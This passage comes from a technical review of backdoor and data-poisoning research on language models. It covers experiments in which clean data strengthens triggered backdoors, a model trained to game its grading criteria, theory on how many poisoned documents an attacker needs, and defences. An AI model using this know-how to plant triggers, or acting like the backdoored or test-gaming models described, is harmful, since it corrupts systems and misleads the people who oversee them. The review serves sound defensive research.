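When the poisoned examples have a distinguishing feature, clean data may only confine the behaviour to prompts that share it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Insecure code alone causes emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but with as little as 10% clean data, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code examples, the rate was 25.0% after training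 on 90% insecure code, and still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

On some questions, harmful answers were most common at an intermediate mixture, and adding more insecure code beyond that point made them rarer. Training on 10,000 clean conversations after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, lowered the rate of harmful answers with the coding cue to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the cue.

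Clarke's team more directly compared poison with and without a trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on examples of risky financial advice, either alone or with 30,000 general instruction examples. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to a range of questions. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 4.8%.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
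|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | – | 19.0 to 25.0% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4 to 6.4% |
| 1,500 | A prompt asking for malice | 30,000 | 49.4 to 54.2% | 3.3 to 5.4% |
| 6,000 | A meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7 to 43.5% | At most 3.6% |

The clean data brought the model back to about its original rate when the poison had no trigger, but when it had one, the same data left the harmful behaviour in place wherever the trigger appeared. The prompt asking for malice may itself explain some of the high rate in the third row, but a tag with no such meaning also worked as a trigger, though with four times as many poisoned examples.

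### Poison that needs clean data

The financial advice was harmful by itself, whereas the poison in the main experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* had little or no effect until the team added clean examples of the same kind.

One experiment used subliminal learning with a trigger. The teacher, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the trigger, a particular first name. The lists contained no words, and a student trained on them for ten epochs never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. This cut the poison share from 100% to 4.8%, but the student now answered ordinary questions in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never when it didn't.

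The other experiments did not depend on subliminal learning:

- **Bird names:** The poisoned examples answered requests containing the trigger name with archaic bird names from a book of 1838. The clean examples used other first names and bird names from the same book that are still current. The team measured how often the model answered unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century.
- **Gaming a test:** The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria used to grade it, under a special prompt that told it to care only about passing. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. The team measured harmful answers to other questions under the special prompt.
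- **Handwritten digits:** The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The clean images showed the same digits without that patch and with correct labels. The team tested whether the patch also made a small image classifier read 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although no poisoned image contained those digits.

| Measured behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate with poison only | Rate with clean data |
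|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Harmful answers under the special prompt | 970, then 194 | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Other digits read as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The rise in harmful answers is the smallest, but in that experiment clean examples replaced poisoned ones, so the total stayed at 970 examples. Replacing four-fifths of the poisoned examples more than doubled the poison's effect. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate of harmful answers stayed close to the original model's.

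The persona rates are probably too high, because they come from a lenient automated judge. A researcher checked 220 answers from runs with Google's Gemma-3 model that the judge had counted as showing the persona, and only 55.5% showed a coherent one. Much of the rest contained old-fashioned fragments, which also appeared only with the trigger name, so the backdoor was real.

The team also varied the share of poisoned lists while keeping the total at 30,000 number lists. The student gave no German answers when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the same mixture produced only 36.7% German answers and the peak came at 35% poison, so the exact position and height of the peak are uncertain.

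### Checking the effect of longer training

With a fixed number of epochs, adding clean data also adds gradient steps, and those extra steps alone might have brought out the behaviour. To check, Clarke's team trained Qwen3-8B on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, the same number as for the largest mixture. It still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists for 7,820 steps produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. The team ran this check only for the largest mixture, so longer training could still have contributed to some of the smaller increases.

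In the experiments with gamed tests and handwritten digits, every run had the same number of steps. The digit classifier processed each poisoned image about 38 times without clean data and only about 8 times with 9,000 clean images, yet the patch worked six times as often with the clean images.

As a control in the bird experiment, the team trained Gemma-3 on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples, for as many steps as the run with 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples. The persona rate was 7.7%, compared with 77.3% in the run with 600 poisoned examples, so long training with plenty of clean data did not make up for the smaller amount of poison.

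The effect doesn't depend on repeating the poison either. After a single pass over 50,000 poisoned lists and a million clean ones, Qwen3-8B answered in German 84.0% of the time when given the trigger name.

### Which clean data helps, and how much poison it takes

Clean examples strengthened the poison most when they matched it in everything except the trigger and the trait. In the bird experiment, current names for the same species as the archaic ones strengthened it more than names of other species did, and general instructions had no effect. General instructions also had no effect in the German experiment when they replaced all the clean number lists. When they replaced half the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. Unrelated data can therefore weaken the effect without removing it if some matching clean data remains.

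In the experiment with gamed tests, the rate of harmful answers under the special prompt was 6.7% with the poison alone and 15.7% with matching clean tasks added. The rate was also higher with most of the clean data that didn't match, at 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding tasks and 7.6% with science and logic questions. With mathematics problems, it was 6.0%.

The trigger was essential in the German experiment. When the team removed the names from every example in nine versions of the experiment, the success rate fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%.

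Clean data was not enough without a minimum amount of poison. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean lists.

| Poisoned lists | Answers in German with the trigger name |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

Without clean data, even 100,000 poisoned lists were not enough for this model. Gemma-3, with 4 billion parameters, could learn from poison alone, but 50,000 poisoned lists gave success rates of only 10 to 30% at the end of training. In a single run with the same model, 2,500 poisoned lists among 97,500 clean ones gave a success rate of 92.0%. So k*, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, fell at least twentyfold as clean data increased. If k* varies as a power of the amount of training data, the exponent is negative over this range.

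With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the backdoor's best success rates from 10–24% to 0–2%. With 200,000 clean lists, a batch of 128 held 0.32 poisoned lists on average. Smaller batches also prevented the backdoor. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 stayed at 0%, while some runs with larger batches reached 24% or 30%.

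Having about one poisoned example in each batch seems to help the backdoor, but this is not a strict rule. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked at 0.48 poisoned examples per batch. Backdoors also worked in Souly's pretraining runs, where poisoned documents were probably dozens or hundreds of steps apart. But those documents openly displayed the planted behaviour, whereas a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of the German instruction, and interference may erase that trace more easily.

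### A regression model of the effect

Clarke's team propose that clean data helps the student work out what the trait depends on. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger. The student could attribute the trait to either one. Let T be the part that it attributes to the task and G the part that it attributes to the trigger, with the whole trait equal to 1. On average, the student minimises

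n_p × (1 − T − G)² + q × n_c × T² + a × T² + c × G²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The first term is small when T and G together account for the trait. The clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so the second term penalises attributing the trait to the task. The constant q measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

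The last two terms represent regularisation, which keeps the student close to the original model. The network presumably represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so it takes a smaller change to link the trait to the task. That makes a much smaller than c. (This a is a different quantity from the dilution exponent.)

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to T and G are zero, which gives

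n_p × (1 − T − G) = c × G = (a + q × n_c) × T

The part of the trait that the student doesn't learn, 1 − T − G, is therefore c/n_p times G, and T is c/(a + q·n_c) times G. These two parts and G must add up to 1. Writing L for the resulting value of G,

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the fraction of the trait that the student shows on an ordinary prompt with the trigger, since such a prompt doesn't contain the task. The term c/n_p is large when there are too few poisoned examples to learn from. The term c/(a + q·n_c) is large when there is too little matching clean data for the student to learn that the task isn't the cause.

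The team illustrated the formula on the German experiment with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean data, the other term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. The student then attributes about 96% of the trait to the task. With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, the other term falls to about 0.015 and L rises to 1/1.315, or about 0.76.

| Clean examples (n_c) | Similarity (q) | c/(a + q·n_c) | L |
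|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 30 | 0.03 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 10,000 matching examples. Beyond that, L approaches a limit of 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here. This limit depends only on the poison, and with 400 poisoned examples it is 0.21.

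The students' internal activations also fit this explanation. The team compared the activations of two students with the change that a German instruction produces in the original model. The student trained only on poison shifted slightly towards German on prompts with and without the trigger name. The student trained on the mixture shifted much more with the trigger name and hardly at all without it.

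The formula may also explain why additional data made so little difference in Souly's fine-tuning runs. Those training sets already contained one refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example, which provided the contrast. The remaining data was unrelated, so its q would have been close to zero.

Other results fit the formula less well. For a fixed total, it puts the peak at a poison share of √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when q = 1. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% would imply a q of only about 0.18 to 0.29, although the clean and poisoned prompts differed in little more than the name. The formula also predicts that no amount of poison works alone, but Gemma-3 learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone. And because the formula doesn't model batches, it can't explain why too much clean data weakened the backdoor again.

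### Clean examples that contain the trigger

All the clean examples in the formula lack the trigger. Clean examples that contain it should have the opposite effect, because they contradict the link between the trigger and the trait. In the same calculation, adding 5,000 of them to the 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples would lower L from 0.76 to about 0.43.

*Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, reports both effects. They fine-tuned models on data in which most answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French text written entirely in capitals. These answers appeared under a special prompt that asked for the unwanted trait. When clean answers appeared under various other prompts, the unwanted trait became much rarer without the special prompt, but the special prompt could still produce it. When some clean answers also appeared under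 the special prompt, that prompt became a less reliable trigger, though the decline was not steady in every setting. Developers can use this method with their own prompt, but not with an attacker's trigger that they don't know about.

### How far the results extend

*Homeopathic Learning* tested two small language models, mostly with LoRA adapters. It did not test pretraining or study model size systematically. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3 differ in family and training settings as well as size, so differences between their thresholds are weak evidence about larger models. How a and c change with size is unknown, so the formula can't be used to predict whether a more sample-efficient model would need less poison or less clean data.

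The training method could matter a great deal. The German backdoor often vanished in later passes with full fine-tuning instead of an adapter. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference with a trait that had no trigger. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that updated all its parameters. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Stronger weight penalties increased the transfer, so regularisation doesn't necessarily protect a model from hidden traits.

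Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor without any contrast between examples. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that clean reinforcement learning raised the rate of a planted behaviour on training prompts from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98%, because the behaviour earned higher rewards.

### Testing and filtering data in isolation

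A developer might test a new data source by fine-tuning a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. In the German experiment, this test would have found nothing, even with the trigger name in the prompts, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the developer mixed the source with clean lists. The test can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a hidden trait without a trigger may show up clearly when the source is used alone and then disappear in the full mixture.

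A more informative test would use a sample of the full mixture and the same training method as the final model. The developer would still have to include the trigger in the test prompts. Sensible candidates for the trigger would be features that are common in one source and rare elsewhere, such as names, templates or formatting.

Filtering by content is unlikely to catch number lists that contain no sign of German. Removing only some of the poison could even strengthen its effect if clean data replaces it, as happened when the number of gamed tests fell from 970 to 194. Clarke's team suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing it with others. They have not tested this as a defence, but it would remove the contrast the model needs, and deleting the names eliminated the German backdoor in every version they tried.

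## What theory explains about size, dilution and poison

The pretraining experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, so predicting what happens in larger models requires a theory of how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. Existing theories describe systems far simpler than a language model. They also differ on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a model learns about the trigger from clean data.

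### Trigger strength and the poison share

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, set out to explain why the number of poisoned examples can stay nearly constant as clean data grow. Their model sorts points into two equally common classes, each a cloud with normally distributed noise. The attacker takes a share ε of one class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength, measured here in units of how much clean data vary in the same direction. The classifier is a single artificial neuron:

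f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The first term is a weighted sum of the inputs, the second depends on the square of one feature of the input, and the sign of f gives the class.

In a linear learner, β is zero. Training on the poison tilts the weights w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to εα. A triggered test point lies a distance α along that direction, so the poison changes its output in proportion to εα². A learner that can adapt its features also uses the squared term, with u pointing at the trigger. The poison then makes β proportional to εα², and the neuron multiplies β by the square of the test point's displacement, α², so the effect is proportional to εα⁴. Fixing u is an idealisation, but when Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

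For a small share, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the attack success rates are

linear: Φ(−m + (1 + 2m²)/m × εα² / (εα² + 2))

feature-learning: Φ(−m + (1 + 2m²)/m × εα⁴ / (εα⁴ + 4))

Here m measures how far apart the classes are, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Accuracy on clean data stays very close to Φ(m), which is 93% when m is 1.5. The table gives the trigger strength needed for 90% attack success at this value of m.

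| Poisoned share of the class (ε) | Linear learner | Feature-learning learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

Cutting the poisoned share 10,000-fold requires a trigger 100 times stronger in the linear learner, but only 10 times stronger in the other. Seddik and Seddik describe this as the theoretical counterpart of what Souly and colleagues observed. The match is only partial because the experimenters did not strengthen the trigger as the data grew. If a trigger is just strong enough for 90% success and the share then falls 22-fold, as it did between the smallest and largest pretraining runs, the success rate drops to 15% under both formulas. That is not far above the 7% error rate without any poison. To regain 90% success with the same trigger, the attacker would have to restore the original share. Feature learning lowers the share an attacker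 needs, but the number of poisoned examples still has to grow in proportion to the data.

The theory could still hold if larger models represented the same trigger more strongly. A 2.2-fold increase in α would offset the 22-fold dilution. But the theory has no term for model size, and a stronger trigger in larger models would not explain the fine-tuning experiments, in which a hundred times more clean data made little difference to a model of fixed size. The numerical tests also used conditions far from those of language models. Their poison shares ranged from 1% to 36%, and the tests based on image collections drew their training points from normal distributions with the same averages and variation as the images.

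The formulas assume the same trigger strength in training and in use, so they do not show whether an attacker could compensate for dilution by exaggerating the trigger only in training. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied this case in classifiers related to linear regression. When they held the test trigger fixed, success peaked at a certain training strength and then declined, because very strongly marked examples are so easy to classify that they hardly change the model. With squared error and a small share, the weight that the model puts on the trigger is proportional to

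εα / (B + Cεα²)

where B and C are constants. The best training strength therefore grows as 1/√ε, and the weight it achieves falls as √ε. A hundredfold dilution leaves the attacker with a tenth of the effect even at the best training strength. Success also peaked and declined in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with 5% poison. At the extreme, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one sufficiently strong poisoned example can be enough, although the strength their proof requires grows with the amount of clean data.

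### Triggers that clean data never contain

The poisoned share matters in these models because clean points also vary in the direction of the trigger, and each one is evidence that this direction is unrelated to the class. If clean data vary half as much in that direction, the same shift counts as twice as strong. The required share then falls to a quarter in the linear learner and a sixteenth in the feature-learning one. With no variation, a tiny share would be enough. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that triggers need less poison where the data vary less, although their commentary claims the opposite. Flynn and colleagues found that attacks worked best in the directions where the data varied least, both in their theory and in ResNet-18.

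*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) analysed the limiting case, where clean data contains no triggered inputs. For example, a spam filter might have a weight for a character that never appears in ordinary email. A million clean emails provide no more information about that weight than a thousand, so the poisoned emails alone determine it.

Manoj and Blum define a model's memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that it could label in any way while still classifying every ordinary input correctly. They prove that a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one. If a linear classifier has d input features and its ordinary data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. If the ordinary data fill the whole space, the capacity can be zero, and then no backdoor of this kind can succeed.

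They also prove that an attack succeeds with a number of poisoned examples of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / η

where η is the acceptable failure rate on triggered inputs and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model's flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that a type of model can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, so this is the closest that theory comes to deriving a constant poison count.

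The formula explains much less about the effect of model size. V grows with the number of parameters, so the formula gives larger numbers for larger models. A linear classifier with 1,000 weights has a V of about 1,000, so for a 1% failure rate the formula gives roughly 100,000 poisoned examples. For a language model, the figure would be far higher than the 250 documents that were enough in practice. The formula gives a number that is always sufficient, but a real attack may need far fewer examples, so it cannot show whether larger models are harder or easier to poison.

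The proof also assumes that the learner fits every training example perfectly. A language model that passes through its corpus once does not, and it may forget one poisoned document before it sees the next, as in Huang and colleagues' theory of interference. The assumption about the trigger is more realistic, since a rare phrase might appear in almost no clean documents. However, it does not fit attacks without a trigger, such as the one in *Phantom Transfer*. Like Manoj and Blum's formula, the regression model in *Homeopathic Learning* is unaffected by unrelated clean data.

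Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, connects the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to sample efficiency. A trigger is a rule that divides prompts into those that activate the backdoor and those that do not. If training on labelled examples plants the backdoor, the training has learned that rule. The attacker therefore needs as many examples as the training procedure needs to learn the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could recover the rule by running the same procedure.

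Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. With accurate labels, the number of examples needed to plant a rule and the number needed to recover it differed by at most one step on the grid of sample sizes tested. When Kaneko based the trigger on a secret too hard to learn from examples, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. If a larger model learns trigger rules from fewer examples, both sides should benefit, although the defender first has to find prompts that activate the backdoor. The theory does not predict how the number of examples needed changes with model size. Kaneko notes that general bounds based on V are loose for models this large.

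### General damage and the poison share

The poison share matters more clearly for general damage. The pretraining runs in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* used models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison was either gibberish or answers in French, each after a trigger. The measure of damage was the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

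The results roughly followed Δ = K × ε^p, where p was not a whole number. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope p and height set by K. Both p and K were greater for larger models at the end of their planned training.

A steeper slope means that damage falls faster as poison becomes rarer, so a larger model is not necessarily more sensitive at every share of poison. Suppose a small model has K = 1 and p = 1.0, and a large one has K = 2 and p = 1.2. The large model suffers more damage when the share is above about 3%, and less below that. Training differences also complicate the comparison. The largest model's learning rate was half that of the smallest, and the listed settings imply that the largest model was trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice the number given by the study's own formula.

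A simple smooth model cannot produce these fractional exponents. Imagine a single parameter θ, and let the loss on clean data be ½κθ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Poison pushes the parameter away from zero with a force εb. Training settles where the two forces balance, at θ = εb/κ, and the loss on clean data has then risen by

½κ × (εb/κ)² = b²ε² / (2κ)

A tenth of the poison therefore does a hundredth of the damage. The study proves that the same holds for models with many parameters, provided the loss is smooth and the clean model is at its minimum. Under those conditions, only whole-number powers of ε can appear in the formula for the damage, and the lowest is normally ε².

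The study attributes the fractional exponents to heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information. In its solvable model, the fraction of clean examples with a value above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner caps the influence of every example at a level τ. A low cap discards information from the extreme examples, while a high cap gives each poisoned example more influence. The best cap depends on the amount of poison, and this dependence produces the fractional exponents.

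Each example in the model affects only one parameter, so the exponent depends on how many examples there are per parameter. With a great many, every parameter receives both clean and poisoned examples, and the clean ones dilute the poison everywhere. Leaving out constants, the damage is

(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

For q = 4, the two terms are equal when τ = ε^(−1/4), and the damage is then proportional to ε^(3/2).

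With only a few examples per parameter, most parameters receive no poison. Where a poisoned example does land, there are too few clean ones to outweigh it. At ten examples per parameter and 0.1% poison, only about 1% of parameters receive any, but the errors there are large. The damage is now

τ^(−q) + ετ²

For q = 4, the terms are equal when τ = ε^(−1/6), and the damage is proportional to ε^(2/3). The answer depends on whether the number of examples per parameter goes to infinity before the poison share goes to zero. The exponents imply that dilution helps by very different amounts.

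| Model | Damage proportional to | Reduction in damage when the share falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | ε² | 10,000 times |
| Heavy-tailed data (q = 4), many examples per parameter | ε^(3/2) | 1,000 times |
| Heavy-tailed data (q = 4), few examples per parameter | ε^(2/3) | 22 times |

The connection to language models is more speculative. The study suggests that the length of training acts like the cap, because longer training lets a model learn directions in which the loss changes only slightly, where poison has the most leverage. This explanation requires a heavy tail, which measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support. It also depends on the assumption that real training runs end near the point where the competing effects balance. The study attributes the different behaviour of small models to a larger mismatch between what training optimises and what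 the evaluation measures, but does not derive that mismatch from their size.

None of this predicts whether a backdoor works. The team also evaluated the models on poisoned text, but they fitted the law only to the results on clean text.

### How sample efficiency could help a defender

So far, learning from fewer examples has looked like an advantage for attackers. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, give a reason to expect the opposite when the defender controls how training works. Suppose that the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, and that the training set has D examples. They conjecture that even the best defence can tolerate only about

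D / n

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. Once there are that many, a random sample of n examples contains about one poisoned example on average. With a million training examples and a task that takes 1,000 to learn, the limit is around 1,000 poisoned examples. If a better learner needed only 500, it would be around 2,000.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems. In one, the learner must match k kinds of input with k labels, and it needs roughly k examples before the relevant kind is likely to appear. In a training set of D examples, about D/k are of that kind, so an attacker who changes about that many can erase the evidence for the right answer. The other two problems are memorising unrelated facts and sorting points from normally distributed clusters. The attacker in these proofs knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples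 as well as add them, which is more than someone who publishes web pages can do.

The conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this reasoning may overestimate the effect of attacks meant to cause general damage, because the poison needed to change one prediction may be incompatible with the poison needed to change another.

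A limit that grows with D is compatible with the success of 250 poisoned documents at every model size, because the limit applies to the best possible defence and ordinary pretraining is not designed as a defence. The largest model in those experiments trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones. If we ignore the unknown constant, D/n is above 250 whenever n is below about 620,000 documents, or a billion tokens. Learning to ignore a meaningless phrase and continue in normal English probably takes less clean text than that, so a defence against 250 poisoned documents may be possible in principle.

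Deep partition aggregation is one defence that would approach the limit if the conjecture is true. The developer divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the one model whose part contains it. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 300 for another, an attacker has to change 200 votes to produce a tie, so the answer is safe against fewer than 200 poisoned examples. The guarantee holds whatever the poison contains, and the developer does not need to know the trigger.

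Sample efficiency determines how small the parts can be. Wang and colleagues made image classifiers more sample-efficient by training them on altered copies of each picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the improved classifiers matched the original accuracy with half the data. This allowed twice as many parts and roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the system could tolerate. On a collection of traffic signs, the classifiers needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the system could tolerate more than three times as many poisoned examples.

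Larger language models could offer the same benefit. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, a model with one billion parameters needs 2.8 times as much text as a model with 10 billion to reach a loss of 2.6. The same corpus could therefore train 2.8 times as many voters of equal quality if the larger model were used, and the guarantee would grow in proportion if their votes were equally decisive.

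The approach would still severely limit the size of each model. Even if every vote were unanimous, a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would take about 500 separate models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with 520 million, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. It is also unclear how the models should vote on long answers that could be worded in many ways. The approach seems more practical for a narrow task, such as filtering training data with a classifier.

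### What a theory of the poison count would need

A theory that predicted k*, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, would have to combine learning from each poisoned example with forgetting between them. A simple calculation shows how a constant count and a constant share could both come out of one process. Suppose each poisoned step strengthens the backdoor by an amount g, each step of training then removes a small fraction r of its strength, and the behaviour appears once the strength reaches h. If the poisoned steps are spread evenly over S steps of training, then

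k* = (h / g) × rS / (1 − e^(−rS))

When there is little forgetting over the whole run, rS is close to zero and k* is about h/g, regardless of the amount of clean data. When rS is large, k* is about (h/g) × rS and grows in proportion to the length of training, consistent with the old assumption that the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. The change between these cases is gradual, and at rS = 1 the attacker needs only 58% more poisoned examples than with no forgetting.

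In the pretraining experiments, k* rose at most 2.5-fold while the number of steps grew 22-fold. If g, h and r were the same at every model size, rS could have been at most about 2.4 in the longest run, so a poisoned step at the beginning would have kept at least 9% of its effect until the end. The formula is only a rough guide, because Souly and colleagues measured forgetting that was closer to logarithmic than exponential, but it shows which quantities are missing.

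Model size could affect g, if larger models learn more from each poisoned step, and r, if their spare capacity reduces interference. The planted behaviour would affect h and g, which could be why 250 documents were enough for gibberish but not for a malicious command. This account can explain the results in *Homeopathic Learning* only if matching clean data sometimes increases g. No existing theory derives these quantities from a network's size, its training data and the behaviour an attacker wants, so for now researchers have to measure the poison count separately for each kind of backdoor.

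## Estimating the risk for the largest models

The largest model that researchers have backdoored with a few hundred pretraining documents had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Current models are much larger, so any estimate of their risk is an extrapolation. For a simple behaviour such as producing gibberish, an attacker probably needs between a few hundred and about 2,000 poisoned documents. Whether an outsider could get that many past a developer's filters depends heavily on the kind of poison.

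### How current models differ from the tested ones

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six open models in unusual detail. The table compares two of them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the largest model from the gibberish experiment.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
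|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gibberish run | 13 billion | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 20 |
| K2-Horizon, 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 22 trillion | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 375 billion | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 660 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |

Some open models are even larger. K3, which Kimi (2026) announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

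Mixture-of-experts designs make it unclear how to apply the earlier results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about as much text for its size as the models in the gibberish experiment if size means total parameters, but more than 30 times as much if it means active parameters. There seems to be no published test of which count matters for backdoors. Jha and colleagues found that overfitting depends on the total, but their largest model had only 8.5 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active.

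Batches have grown too. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger model's batches reached 94.4 million tokens, so its 33 trillion tokens took at least 350,000 gradient steps. With batches of 2 million tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken 130,000 steps. The data grew 127-fold, but the number of steps that could overwrite a backdoor may have grown only about threefold. But each poisoned document probably has less influence on its step, because a document of 1,680 tokens is 1/1,200 of the smaller batch and 1/56,000 of the larger.

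Current models also go through extensive training after pretraining, which the gibberish experiment did not include. The largest K2-Horizon model processed about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data and 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning examples, and also went through reinforcement learning. Those two amounts of text together are more than eight times what the 13-billion-parameter model processed in total.

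Finally, about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote or rewrote them. An outsider can influence that text only indirectly, through the web pages that those models learned from or rewrote.

### From 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion

Fifteen trillion tokens is about 58 times 260 billion. Setting aside any effect of model size, suppose that k*, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, grows as Dᵃ, where D is the number of training tokens. Then

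k* = 250 × (D / 260 billion)ᵃ

| Exponent a | Documents needed at 15 trillion tokens | At 33 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant number) | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 375 | 410 |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 2,800 |
| 1 (constant share) | 14,400 | 31,700 |

These figures apply only to the gibberish backdoor when it is planted with documents of about 1,680 tokens and tested at the end of pretraining. They may also be up to 2.5 times too high, because the true threshold in the experiment was between 100 and 250 documents.

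The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggested an exponent of at most 0.05, which would give about 300 documents at 15 trillion tokens. But nobody has measured the exponent for pretraining in this range, and an exponent that is small at small scale may not stay small as scale increases.

The simple forgetting formula from the discussion of theory shows why. Suppose that a poisoned step at the start of the 13-billion-parameter run kept 90% of its effect until the end. Forgetting would then raise the number of documents needed by about 5%, which the experiments could not have detected. With the same forgetting per step and 58 times as many steps, the attacker would need almost six times as many documents, or about 1,450. If larger batches meant only three times as many steps, the attacker would need about a tenth more documents, not counting any needed to offset each document's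 weaker influence in a larger batch. Forgetting in the experiments was slower than this formula assumes, so 1,450 may be too high.

Other poisoning exponents do change during training. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the exponent linking general damage to the poison share drifted steadily during the training of a single 774-million-parameter model.

Model size could lower the number of documents. If b, the exponent for size, is 0.2, as a rough estimate suggests, the number for the largest K2-Horizon model would halve if the effect depends on total parameters, but fall by only about a tenth if it depends on active parameters.

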